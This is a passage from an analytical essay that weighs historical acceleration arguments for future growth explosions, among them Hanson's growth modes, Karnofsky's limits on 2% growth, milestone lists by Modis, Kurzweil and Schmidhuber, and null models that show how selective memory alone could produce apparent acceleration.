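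A weak prior toward faster growth conflicts less than one might expect with the views of economists who are sceptical of rapid growth in the near future. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, but they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

### Objections and Hanson's replies

The quantity in the table changes from row to row, and there is no obvious way to compare a doubling of one quantity with a doubling of another. Hanson concedes that brain size "isn't directly comparable" with economic output. He includes it because an economy of human-like creatures couldn't begin until there was an animal with hands and a large enough brain. That is a good reason to think brains mattered, but it doesn't justify applying the number 16 to the economy.

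If Hanson had measured the diameter of the largest brain instead of its volume, the brain era would have had about 5 doublings instead of 16, because each doubling of the diameter is three doublings of the volume. Brain growth would then also suggest that a change is overdue, and would no longer give the date of 2075. The choice of measure is less of a problem for the hunting, farming and industrial eras, since Hanson measures all three by world output.

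There are also very few cases. Hanson wrote in 2008 that another transition would be at least the third and perhaps the fifth, which means two to four so far. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* counts five, although the five eras it describes have only four boundaries between them. With so few cases, every choice about what to include matters. In the 2004 essay, Hanson was struck that each mode grew 150 to 300 times faster than its predecessor. That narrow range depends on starting with the universe and giving industry a six-year doubling time. If we start with genomes and use the 15-year figure, the speed-ups range from about 15-fold to 250-fold.

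A reader of Hanson's post *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" isn't much of a prediction. If growth took off in 2130, Hanson would be right, but most people who had heard the forecast would be dead. The forecast has also shifted. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, Hanson expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. That same month, he wrote in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, a paper about the supply and demand of investment, that historical trends suggested a wait of about a century and a half. In the later posts, he allows a century or so from when they were written.

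In that post Hanson looks for a test in the past. If the switch to farming was as smooth as the switch to industry, growth should have picked up gradually between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. Many archaeologists had described a sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. Hanson cites findings that favour gradual change: hunters in South Africa were making stone-pointed spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later villages.

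These findings count against a sudden revolution, but they also fit models other than Hanson's. We would also expect early roots and gradual change from a smooth hyperbola with no separate modes. Spears and settlements also don't measure how fast the population was growing. And Hanson announced the test in the same post as the results, so he already knew the results when he announced it.

The CES model offers a better test, though Hanson doesn't present it as one. It implies that a new mode is already growing at its own fast rate, on a small scale, long before it affects the whole economy. Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took around a century to double. An observer today could look for something that has kept doubling every few weeks without slowing as it grows. The best candidate in his paper, computer hardware,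 was doubling every one to two years, which would point to a much slower new mode.

### Labour from factories

Even if the pattern is good, we can't infer from it what would cause the next change. Hanson excludes most technologies because they affect too small a part of the economy. Radical nanotechnology, for example, would at most cut the capital costs of manufacturing, and manufacturing is less than a tenth of US output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he looks for something that replaces human labour.

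He calls the result a labour-from-factories explosion. A typical factory today produces goods worth its own cost within a few months. If factories could make everything they need, their number could therefore double every few months. But they can't make workers, and a human population takes decades to double. Machines that could do almost every job would remove this limit. Output would then be proportional to capital alone, which economists write as Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital and A is output per unit of capital. If a factory earns back its cost in four months and its owners spend everything it earns on new factories, the number of factories doubles in about four months. If they spend half, it takes about eight.

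This gives economic takeoff without runaway growth in intelligence. Hanson stresses that his forecast depends only on machines being able to do most important mental tasks as well as people, not on how quickly they become smarter. But "most" is a demanding condition. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that still hold everything else back.

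When Finney reposted the essay, he saw a tension with Hanson's earlier work. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, so a single invention was unlikely to push it quickly into very fast growth. Finney asked how uploads (computer copies of human brains) could do so. The essay partly answers this. Computers so far have mostly made human workers more productive, and the number of people has still limited growth, whereas a full substitute for workers would remove that limit. But this answer concerns how fast the economy could grow after the change, and doesn't show that firms, laws and supply chains would adapt within five years.

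The factory argument doesn't depend on historical evidence such as measurements of fossil brains. Hanson thinks history adds a second, independent reason, because the change is "scheduled to arrive roughly when prior trends led us to expect". His own estimates for AI make that doubtful. Bergal (2019) reported after a conversation with Hanson that he thought human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated magazine answer from when GPT-3 and DALL-E were making news, Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 and was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't come within thirty years. He expected the economy to double every few months once it did. By 2150, industry would have gone through about 19 doublings, more than hunting, farming or brains did. Hanson bases the date on how small a share of income goes to AI and how slowly that share has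 risen, not on how long past modes lasted.

Hanson's latest research topic concerns a different threat to the pattern. The host of the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* introduces it as the breakdown of cultural evolution and the danger that this breakdown will end our civilization. The growth-mode forecast counts doublings of the industrial economy and assumes that they continue until its successor appears. A long decline would stop them before then.

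### Why few transitions count against any one cause

Hanson also uses the rarity of past transitions to argue against the popular theory that the next one will be an intelligence explosion, in which smarter machines get better at making smarter machines. If thousands of factors matter for growth, he says, there are millions of possible feedback loops among them. For instance, dense cities produce more innovation, which makes taller buildings and denser cities possible. Good tutorial videos teach skills, including how to make tutorial videos. Yet history contains perhaps five big jumps in the growth rate. Almost all of these loops must therefore have failed to cause one, so anyone who favours a particular loop needs strong evidence beyond a plausible story.

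The point is a good corrective, but it also applies to Hanson's own candidate, labour from factories. He exempts it because standard growth theory shows how it would work and roughly how fast. That is the right kind of evidence, and a defender of the intelligence explosion could try to supply it too. The comparison with millions of other loops is also misleading, because most of them involve only a small part of the economy, which is Hanson's own reason for dismissing nanotechnology. A loop that could replace most human thinking belongs to a much smaller group, so the low success rate of loops such as tutorial videos is weak evidence about it.

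He also argues that if an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as smart as people, the factory explosion would come first, because those machines could already replace workers. This follows only if machines learn to do research and ordinary work at about the same time. Software that was excellent at AI research but useless in a warehouse could start improving its successors while factories still depended on people.

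## The case for the sequence as a motivating story

Hanson uses past accelerations to estimate the chance of another one. The long timeline can also be used more modestly, to correct the assumption that the present pace of change is normal. People who have known only growth of a few percent a year tend to expect it to continue. The history of the last few thousand years should weaken that expectation, even if it doesn't show what will happen instead.

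The main statement of this view is in two 2021 essays by Holden Karnofsky, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* and *This Can't Go On*. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was helping to lead Open Philanthropy when he wrote them. He now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

In the second essay, Karnofsky charts the world economy twice from the same data. The chart that begins in 1950 is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes it natural to extend. The chart that begins in 5000 BC steepens until it is nearly vertical. He draws dotted lines from its end to show stagnation, a growth explosion and collapse as possible futures. He thinks almost all news and analysis assumes the steady growth in the first chart. He wants some people to plan for a future in which that growth ends, though he doesn't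 want everyone to abandon the assumption.

Popular versions of the story work in much the same way. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar compresses the history of the universe into a single year. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, each day of that year covers about 38 million years and each second about 440 years. Farming begins 25 seconds before midnight on 31 December, and the Industrial Revolution about half a second before midnight. The calendar ends at midnight, which is the present, so it gives readers a better sense of scale but no forecast.

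In his 2015 essay *The AI Revolution*, on his blog Wait But Why, Tim Urban imagines bringing someone from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill them. To give someone else as bad a shock in 1750, that person would have to fetch them from about 12,000 BC, and the person from 12,000 BC would have to go back more than 100,000 years to do the same. The thought experiment makes acceleration vivid, but nobody can measure the shock. Urban also draws a figure standing on a graph just before the line shoots upward. He assumes the steep rise, which a forecaster would need to establish.

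### How long 2% growth can last

Karnofsky's best argument needs no milestones at all. Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have doubled about 234 times:

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

He then estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy. He takes a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the sun, and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom, which makes the count as large as possible:

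(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30 kg) / (1.67 × 10^-27 kg) ≈ 5 × 10^69

Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. People couldn't get more atoms from outside the galaxy, because even light couldn't reach its edge in 8,200 years.

The result hardly depends on the details. At 2% growth, an economy becomes ten times larger every 116 years, so misestimating the number of atoms by a factor of a million moves the date by only about 700 years. Halving the growth rate to 1% roughly doubles the time, to about 16,000 years. Karnofsky also cites a calculation in which energy use reaches a limit sooner. If it grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

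Some readers objected that economic value doesn't have to use up atoms. A better song needs no more matter than a worse one, so perhaps creativity could keep growth going forever. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* by granting some extravagant assumptions. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that for every atom in the galaxy, a person lived a full year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would still overtake this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky says 9,150, because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to be about 20 billion times better still.

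He concedes that this doesn't prove endless growth impossible, but asks why anyone would expect it when the 2% trend is only a couple of centuries old. His argument seems enough to establish that present growth won't last ten thousand years. It is much weaker evidence about this century, since growth of 2% a year would make the economy only about four times larger by 2100, which takes two of the 234 doublings.

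The limit also applies to the number of doublings, whatever their speed:

| Doubling time | Time to complete 234 doublings |
|---|---|
| 35 years | 8,200 years |
| 15 years | 3,500 years |
| 1 year | 234 years |
| 1 month | About 20 years |

An economy that stagnates or collapses would never complete them. The arithmetic is compatible with all these futures and isn't evidence for any one over the others. Karnofsky thinks a growth explosion is more likely than stagnation because growth has sped up in the past, and he writes that an explosion "would arguably be right on trend". He relies on a curve that David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted to past economic output, and he acknowledges a dispute over whether it has the right shape. His forecast is based on economic data, and the number of atoms in the galaxy doesn't support it.

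Karnofsky also cites Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which begins in 4 million BC but devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. He admits that reference books may favour the recent past but thinks the overall impression is right, partly because economic growth shows a similar pattern. If the page count is credible because it matches the growth data, it adds little evidence beyond them.

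### Why every future looks strange

*All Possible Views* deals with the tendency to dismiss forecasts of rapid change because they seem too grand to be true. Karnofsky thinks AI could start a productivity explosion this century, after which humans or their digital descendants might settle the galaxy. This would put people alive today at the very start of a brief and decisive period in the galaxy's history. He writes that for years he was sceptical of such claims mainly for this reason.

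Karnofsky answers that the alternatives are strange too. If settling the galaxy takes another 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilization has existed, that delay would be less than a pixel wide on a timeline of billions of years, and people today would still be among the earliest who will ever live. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion only by believing that nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky gives the various reasons for believing this a combined probability of more than 50%, but he finds it odd to be nearly certain of them. In introducing an interview with him, 80,000 Hours summarizes his view as the claim that a boring future seems coherent only until someone examines it closely.

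This removes much of the suspicion, but some remains. The universe has lasted about 138 million centuries, so the claim that this century is the decisive one can seem hopelessly improbable. Someone who expects the galaxy to be settled within 100,000 years accepts that we live in a special period of 1,000 centuries. But they still need a reason to choose this century over the other 999, and a timeline on which 100,000 years is too short to see can't provide one.

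Karnofsky looks for that reason in AI. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he separates the claim that a galaxy-wide future will happen from the claim that it will arrive early, and says the second depends on technology that can copy or automate what people do to drive the economy. The story is meant to lower the standard of proof. Karnofsky (2021) says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the arrival of such AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it seems.

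The lesson people take from the timeline also depends on who is telling it, even when the tellers agree on the astronomy. Ann Druyan and Carl Sagan looked at a photograph of Earth as a pale dot in space and saw evidence that people overestimate their own importance. Karnofsky quotes them and draws the opposite lesson, that what people do on this dot could matter for billions of years.

### Does the story make AI seem inevitable?

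Critics worry that a story about the whole of history can make a possible outcome seem inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides those who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, which thinks this is certain, and a weak camp, which thinks it is probable. Its main example of the strong camp is Kurzweil, who extends his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe and calls the singularity our "destiny". Forecasters who are more confident of the outcome than of any way of reaching it are relying on the story instead of an argument. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, for example, wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict how the singularity would come about, and that this was "not important".

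Fisher and Severini add that believing AGI is certain to arrive can make its arrival more likely, because the belief gives governments and companies a reason to race to get there first. This is plausible, though they don't measure how much investment comes from such beliefs. Their claim is also about the story's effects, which could be harmful even if the story were true. A forecaster who wants to allow for the effect can look directly at spending on AI.

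The charge fits Kurzweil better than Karnofsky, whom they don't discuss. Karnofsky expects an explosion to depend on the right technology, and he takes stagnation and collapse seriously. Still, he compares humanity to passengers on a plane speeding down a runway. He allows that the plane might stop, but the image favours takeoff because that is the usual outcome.

Fisher and Severini ask too much of their opponents in one respect. They write that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must show that the historical process stays much the same over the long term and that technology will keep growing exponentially. But a forecaster might expect AGI without relying on a theory of history, for example because AI systems keep improving at human tasks or because a particular research method looks promising.

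### An evolutionary version of the story

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, presents an AI-driven singularity as the continuation of an acceleration that began with life. He gives five landmarks:

| Landmark | Years ago | Gap to the next, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.5 to 4 billion | 1.5 billion years |
| First cells with complex internal structures | 2 to 2.5 billion | 1.25 billion years |
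| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 500 million years |
| First vertebrates | 500 million | 497 million years |
| Genus *Homo* | 3 million | None |

The last two gaps are almost equal, so these dates alone are weak evidence of acceleration. Erden describes the gaps as comparable, "even somewhat shortening", and argues that organisms gained far more complexity at each step. But the exponential curve is part of his framing, because he gives no measure of complexity and says in a note that he uses "exponential" conceptually, for any process that keeps speeding up by building on its own improvements.

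His evidence concerns how evolution could build on earlier results. Much of an animal's body plan depends on old genes that evolution can reuse by changing where and when they are active. When a gene that normally directs eye development in fruit flies became active in the wing, eye-like structures with light-sensitive cells grew there, though the fly couldn't see with them. Muscles, nerves and blood vessels also grow to fit the bones around them, so a mutation that lengthens a limb doesn't need matching mutations for every other tissue. These findings help explain how a small genetic change can have a large effect. They don't show that evolution as a whole has sped up, let alone that technology will.

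Erden sees no path from current machine learning to a singularity, and he doesn't use the long history to predict that current AI will take off. He argues that machine learning lacks the mechanism that evolution has, because neural networks tend to destroy old knowledge when they are trained on something new. He thinks a different design, with reusable parts that people can understand, could provide a path in the near future. That was his judgement of AI in early 2025, and evidence about newer systems could overturn it even if the evidence about evolution stayed the same. He also rejects part of the fatalism that worries Fisher and Severini. He thinks self-reinforcing improvement would lead to a singularity, but that whether people control the process would be largely a matter of choice.

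### When a story should change a belief

A story can be a good reason to change a forecast if it raises a possibility the forecaster had overlooked. Suppose someone assigns 80% to steady growth and 20% to slow decline, leaving nothing for explosive growth because it never occurred to them. No evidence can correct this, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. If Karnofsky's chart makes them notice the omission, they should set aside some probability for an explosion, and some for collapse. Tom Davidson's argument from ignorance, that we understand growth too poorly to rule out an explosion, has a similar purpose.

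The story can introduce a neglected possibility, but the forecaster needs something else, such as Hanson's count of past growth modes or evidence about AI, to decide how much probability to give it. Once the forecaster has included the possibility, hearing the story again should not change the estimate. A vivid account of an alien invasion could also introduce a neglected possibility, but its vividness would be no reason to think an invasion likely.

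Treating each retelling of the same history as new evidence is a mistake. A forecaster might give explosive growth a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and think the historical record is three times as probable if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The record then raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If they multiply by three again after reading a milestone list drawn from the same history, they reach 50%. Doing so once more after reading a popular essay about the list takes them to 75%, although neither the list nor the essay added any evidence.

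Modis included the dates from Sagan's calendar in his pool, Kurzweil took his list from Modis, and Urban builds on Kurzweil. A reader who meets all four acceleration sequences could easily think, wrongly, that four people had found the same pattern independently.

Expert opinion can also reflect the same history. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of AI experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of the experts had already absorbed those arguments. They note that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had organized, but they have no data on why the respondents answered as they did. If some experts expected AGI because they had seen Kurzweil's charts, a forecaster who used both the charts and the survey as evidence would be counting the charts twice.

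## The case that the sequence carries no information or points to slowing

Many sceptics doubt that a milestone list is evidence about the pace of change, because people who write history might produce shrinking gaps between milestones whether or not change had sped up. Modis, who compiled the longer list, does treat it as evidence, but he thinks it shows that change is now about as fast as it will ever be. These two views don't support each other, because if the shrinking gaps come from how people remember the past, the list can't be evidence of either a slowdown or a speed-up.

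### A historian who keeps three events per tenfold span

A sceptic needs a null model, a description of what the data would look like without real acceleration. Suppose important events happen at a steady pace of one a year. A historian can't list them all, so she keeps three from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and three from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. That means she keeps one event in 30 from the most recent span and one in 3,000 from the oldest.

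If she spaces her choices evenly on a logarithmic scale, each event is about 2.15 times as old as the next, because 2.15 is the cube root of 10. The dates then depend on when she writes:

| Years before writing | Gap to the next event | Date if she writes in 2026 | Date if she writes in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 536 years | 1026 | 500 |
| 464 | 249 years | 1562 | 1036 |
| 215 | 115 years | 1811 | 1285 |
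| 100 | 54 years | 1926 | 1400 |
| 46 | 25 years | 1980 | 1454 |
| 22 | 12 years | 2004 | 1478 |
| 10 | 5 years | 2016 | 1490 |

Both historians see the gaps shrink by the same factor and history converge on the year in which each is writing. A European in 1500 could easily have found events for the last column, such as the appearance of spectacles in the 1280s, the printing of Gutenberg's Bible in the 1450s, and Columbus's Atlantic crossing in 1492.

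Each gap is 54% of the age of the event before it. For the historian of 2026, the number of turning points per year is therefore:

ρ = 1.87 / (2026 − t)

Korotayev's fit to Panov's list was 1.886 / (2027 − t). Its closeness to the null model's 1.87 means little, since we could have had the historian keep two events or four. It matters more that the null model produces a hyperbola at all. Korotayev was impressed that the power in his equation came out so close to 1 for both lists. But if a historian gives equal space to every tenfold span, her list will form a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and the power will always be exactly 1, even if events happen at a steady pace.

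Modis's milestones follow much the same pattern. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) fits them with a curve on which each gap is 2.11 times as long as the next, or about three milestones per tenfold span.

Suppose that a real acceleration would produce such a list 95% of the time, and that a steady world with selective historians would produce one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, and someone who gave acceleration a 10% chance before seeing the list should now give it 10.5%. The ratio is this low only if we are confident that historians select events in this way. If we give that a 50% chance, and assume that a steady world would not produce such a list otherwise, the ratio rises to about 2.1 and the estimate to 19%.

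The null model doesn't fit perfectly. Modis counted back from 2000, so the null model predicts gaps of 121, 54 and 27 years after his entries for 1775, 1900 and 1950. The actual gaps are 125, 50 and 45 years. The first two are close to the predictions, but the last is much longer, and the model predicts two milestones, around 1977 and 1989, that Modis doesn't list. Korotayev's singularity dates fall more than twenty years after Modis and Panov made their lists, whereas the null model would put them at the time of writing. But Panov's own calculation gave 2004, the year before his paper came out.

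Lists compiled in different centuries would provide a better test. If the acceleration is real, a list compiled in 1500 should converge on roughly the same date as one compiled in 2000. Alexander claims that economic data pass a similar test, since a Roman or a Victorian who extended the economic trend of his own time would also have arrived at the early 21st century. If he is right, selective memory can't fully explain the output figures, but that doesn't show that the acceleration in lists of events is real.

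### Schmidhuber's lifetimes

Jürgen Schmidhuber found a convergence of his own and then explained why it might be an illusion. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* dates the first mechanical calculator to 1623, Charles Babbage's program-controlled computer to the 1830s, the founding theory and first working computers to the 1930s and early 1940s, and the World Wide Web to 1990. The gaps are very roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If the next gap is 25 years and the halving continues, the remaining gaps add up to 50 years and the series ends in 2040.

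He expected the next radical change by 2015. Nothing that year was as important as the Web, though on a generous reading the advances in neural networks a few years earlier could count.

Schmidhuber then found the same halving in 40,000 years of human history. He counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow came at 256, farming at 128, writing at 64, and so on down to the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime. He allows each date an error of about 10%.

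With that much room for error, the end date hardly matters for the older entries. Moving it from 2040 to 2006, about when he was writing, changes the age of anything before 1700 by less than 10%. Seven of his eleven past entries therefore fit either date equally well. The recent entries do have to change, but it is easy to find replacements:

| Lifetimes before the end | Date if history ends in 2040 | Schmidhuber's entry | Date if it ends in 2006 | An event that would fit |
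|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines | 1686 | Newton's *Principia* (1687) |
| 2 | 1880 | Cheap electricity, combustion engines | 1846 | Morse's first telegraph line (1844) |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft | 1926 | Quantum mechanics (1925–26) |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web | 1966 | Moon landing (1969) |

Some of Schmidhuber's entries also cover many events. The one for 1400 includes the Mongol Empire, guns, the voyages of exploration, the Renaissance, printing and the Reformation. The Mongol Empire was at its largest in the late 1200s and the Reformation began in 1517, so each is off by nearly 20% of the 640 years between 1400 and 2040. Schmidhuber puts the origin of zero around 520 BC, in the same entry as Greek democracy, while Modis puts it in a cluster dated to about AD 560. Zero fits a smooth acceleration in both lists, although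 the two dates are more than a thousand years apart.

Schmidhuber asks readers to take his list "with a grain of salt". He was born in 1963, would very much like to witness the end point, and doesn't expect to live long past 2040, so he may have noticed the patterns that suited his wishes and ignored others. He suspects that Kurzweil's sources have a similar bias because all the historians among them are contemporary. He suggests that a historian in 1525 could have started from Western printing in about 1444, added the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540.

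Schmidhuber then proposes, as a general explanation, that individual memories and history books may give the same amount of space to periods that double in length as they go back. Events from four to eight lifetimes ago would get as much space as events from two to four lifetimes ago. This is the null model with doublings in place of tenfold spans. Every generation would see history speeding up toward its own time, and Schmidhuber thinks this may be why there have always been plenty of prophets announcing that the end is near.

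He offers this as a question and doesn't test it. His historian of 1525 is imaginary, and real chronicles from that period might show a different pattern. But to make the list nearly worthless as evidence, the sceptic only has to show that people would probably have written something like it whether or not history accelerated.

Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007), an essay on the past and future of AI, repeats the warning about memory but keeps the forecast and extends the list to 2020 and 2030. For 2030 he asks whether programs that rewrite their own code will begin a runaway evolution of "superminds", with more revolutions in the decade before 2040 than in all previous millennia.

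### Cherry-picking, and two replies

Critics of Kurzweil say he picks the examples that accelerate and leaves out the rest. Computing power has grown enormously, but the speed record for a crewed jet dates from 1976, and no faster airliner replaced Concorde when it retired in 2003. Nuclear power, drug discovery and construction have not followed a curve like computing's either. A defender could cite DNA sequencing, which has progressed even faster than computing. Trading examples can't settle the matter unless both sides first agree on which technologies to count.

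The usual defense of milestone lists is that Modis pooled dates from many sources, so the pattern can't reflect one person's taste. This answers part of the objection. Suppose thirteen compilers have independent quirks but all remember the recent past better. Averaging their lists shrinks the effect of the quirks by a factor of about 3.6, the square root of 13, but leaves the shared bias unchanged. The pooled list could even be more misleading than a single list, because the agreement among its sources looks like confirmation.

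The sources were also less independent than the reply suggests. Modis admits that he supplied the dates for one list himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that the other lists heavily influenced both. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. To compile the newer list of human milestones in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. He used lists from Sagan, Boyer, and himself and a colleague, and added 25 milestones that ChatGPT produced and he checked and edited. Four other scientists each suggested one or two additions after seeing the list. ChatGPT was trained on human writing, so it is likely to reproduce people's bias toward recent events.

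Modis's time bins are another problem because they widen by a roughly constant factor going back in time. Taking one milestone from each bin would produce gaps that shrink by a roughly constant factor toward the present, even if the dates had no natural clusters. The bins can't explain why there are so many recent dates, but they can make the shrinking look more regular than it is.

Modis, who assembled the milestones, concedes that the objection has force. In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, he wonders whether there has been any acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list, and he asks whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He concludes that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

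Another way to answer the charge is to measure something instead of listing events. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second for every gram of its mass. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson finds values of 0.01 to 100 ergs per second per gram for stars and galaxies and 1,000 to 100,000 for plants and animals. (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.) For people and their ancestors he also gives the power used per person, from which we can work out how quickly it doubled:

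| Group | Years ago | Power per person | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines (early relatives of humans) | 3 million | 0.1 kW | None |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 | 0.2 kW | 2.7 million years |
| Farmers | 10,000 | 0.6 kW | 180,000 years |
| Early industrial societies | 200 | 1.6 kW | 7,000 years |
| World average today | 0 | 2.6 kW | 290 years |

Chaisson's reply largely succeeds, at least for human history. The early figures for energy use are rough estimates, but they are part of better evidence of acceleration than a list of dates. A historian might overlook important events in the distant past, but that wouldn't explain why early farmers used less energy than people do today.

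Energy rate density works less well as a measure of complexity across the whole universe. Chaisson gets his figure for modern society, about 500,000 ergs per second per gram, by dividing each person's 2.6 kilowatts by roughly 50 kilograms of body weight. If we also counted a tonne of buildings and machines per person, the figure would drop to about 25,000, below his value for hunter-gatherers. Chaisson also chooses which systems to put on his chart, so selection bias could affect the pattern.

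The measure also doesn't point to a takeoff, because a doubling time of 290 years is very slow compared with any forecast in this debate. Chaisson says he is sceptical of forecasting in general. He expects total energy use to keep growing but thinks energy use per person in cities will eventually level off along an S-curve, as it may already have done in Toronto.

He also points to a physical limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Eight more doublings of energy use from non-renewable sources would warm the Earth's surface by about 3°C, even without greenhouse gases. At 2% growth a year, those doublings would take about 280 years. If a takeoff doubled energy use every year, they would take eight years.

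### Modis's S-curve

While Kurzweil used Modis's milestones to illustrate endless acceleration, Modis himself thought they fitted a logistic curve better. On a logistic, growth depends both on how much has already happened and on how much remains:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the amount of growth so far, M is the ceiling and a is a constant. Early on, X is far below M, so it grows exponentially. Growth is fastest when X is half of M, then slows as X approaches M. The rate of growth follows a bell-shaped curve over time.

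Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic's bell curve to his complexity values, in which a shorter gap counts as a larger jump. He plotted both against the number of the milestone instead of the calendar year. If the added complexity grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, the gaps shrink by a constant factor, as in the null model. If it follows the bell curve, the gaps shrink for a while and then lengthen. The two curves gave very different dates for the milestones after the internet in 1995:

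| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis deserves credit for publishing dates that could be proved wrong, as few other compilers did. In a twenty-year update to the 2002 forecast, he found no milestones at the exponential's first three dates, which he now gave as 2008, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 the exponential would have produced a milestone every six days. Modis still expected the next milestone around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

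In 2025 Modis changed his mind about the date and counted AI as a milestone that had arrived in 2023, 14 years later than the exponential had predicted and 10 years earlier than the logistic had. The logistic came closer, but the gap after the internet was 28 years instead of the expected 38, so the pace was faster than the logistic predicted. Modis also decided for himself that 2023 was a milestone while 2009, 2015 and 2018 were not. Someone who counted the smartphone, which spread from 2007, could have judged the exponential's prediction of 2009 a success.

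The peak also moved. In 2012 he put it in the mid-1990s. His latest fit puts it about 70% of the way from the internet milestone to the AI milestone, or around 2015. If the peak keeps moving as the list grows, we may be near it only because we live at the end of the list.

The predicted slowdown has also moved later. The constants Modis published in 2026 give a gap of 27 years after AI, which puts his next milestone in 2050. The following gaps are about 35 and 57 years, which puts later milestones around 2085 and 2142. His curve therefore doesn't predict a longer gap until after 2050, and nobody could confirm one until the 2080s.

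### Why the early part of an S-curve looks exponential

Modis argues that every natural process that grows exponentially is following an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth must eventually stop, but expects the limit to matter only after the singularity. So they disagree about when growth will slow, and the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about that.

Suppose a process has reached a fraction p of its ceiling. The matching exponential is then higher than the logistic by:

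p / (1 − p)

When growth reaches 1% of its ceiling, the exponential curve is about 1% higher than the logistic curve. The gap is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling and 33% at a quarter, and at the halfway point the exponential is twice as high. If the measurements were off by up to 30%, the margin Panov allowed for his dates, the two curves would be hard to tell apart until growth had reached nearly a quarter of its ceiling.

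Ninety years of data on American oil production, for example, gave little reason to prefer a logistic curve over an exponential. Modis found that the two curves fitted cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about equally well. By 1951, the total had reached about 20% of its eventual ceiling.

Even after choosing a logistic curve, a forecaster may get the ceiling badly wrong. Modis fitted one to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. That is nearly 200 times the ceiling of about 9 billion he got when he fitted one to the figures since 1950.

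The bell curve that Modis fits to his milestones departs from an exponential sooner than the logistic does, and by the bell curve's peak the exponential is already four times as high. If we were at the peak, good data should therefore show it, but the original milestones provide very little data on this. His exponential implies a gap of about 29 years after the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. The gap in his list, the last he could measure at the time, is 45 years. If he had ended it with the personal computer around 1980 instead of the internet in 1995, it would have been about 30 years and the sign of a slowdown would have disappeared.

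In 2002 Modis chose the logistic because of the quality of its fit and "common sense". Ten years later he called the better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments" and relied more on how implausible the exponential's forecasts were. Their implausibility is a good reason to reject a forecast of a milestone every six days, but it doesn't show that growth will follow a logistic. Many other curves also stay finite in 2022, including one that speeds up for another century and then levels off.

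He has since dropped all the milestones before the domestication of fire, partly because they barely affect the result. He adds that every milestone before the Renaissance follows a purely exponential trend. We therefore can't use the billions of years of cosmic and biological history to choose between his forecast and Kurzweil's, and have to rely on a handful of milestones from the last 500 years.

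### Other reasons to expect a peak

Modis has two further arguments that don't depend on the dates alone. The first is an analogy with stirring cream into coffee. The arrangement is simple to describe before stirring, when the cream sits on top, and again once the cream has mixed in completely. In between, there are swirls that would take a long time to describe, so complexity rises and then falls while disorder keeps increasing. Modis suggests that society may be near the stage of greatest complexity.

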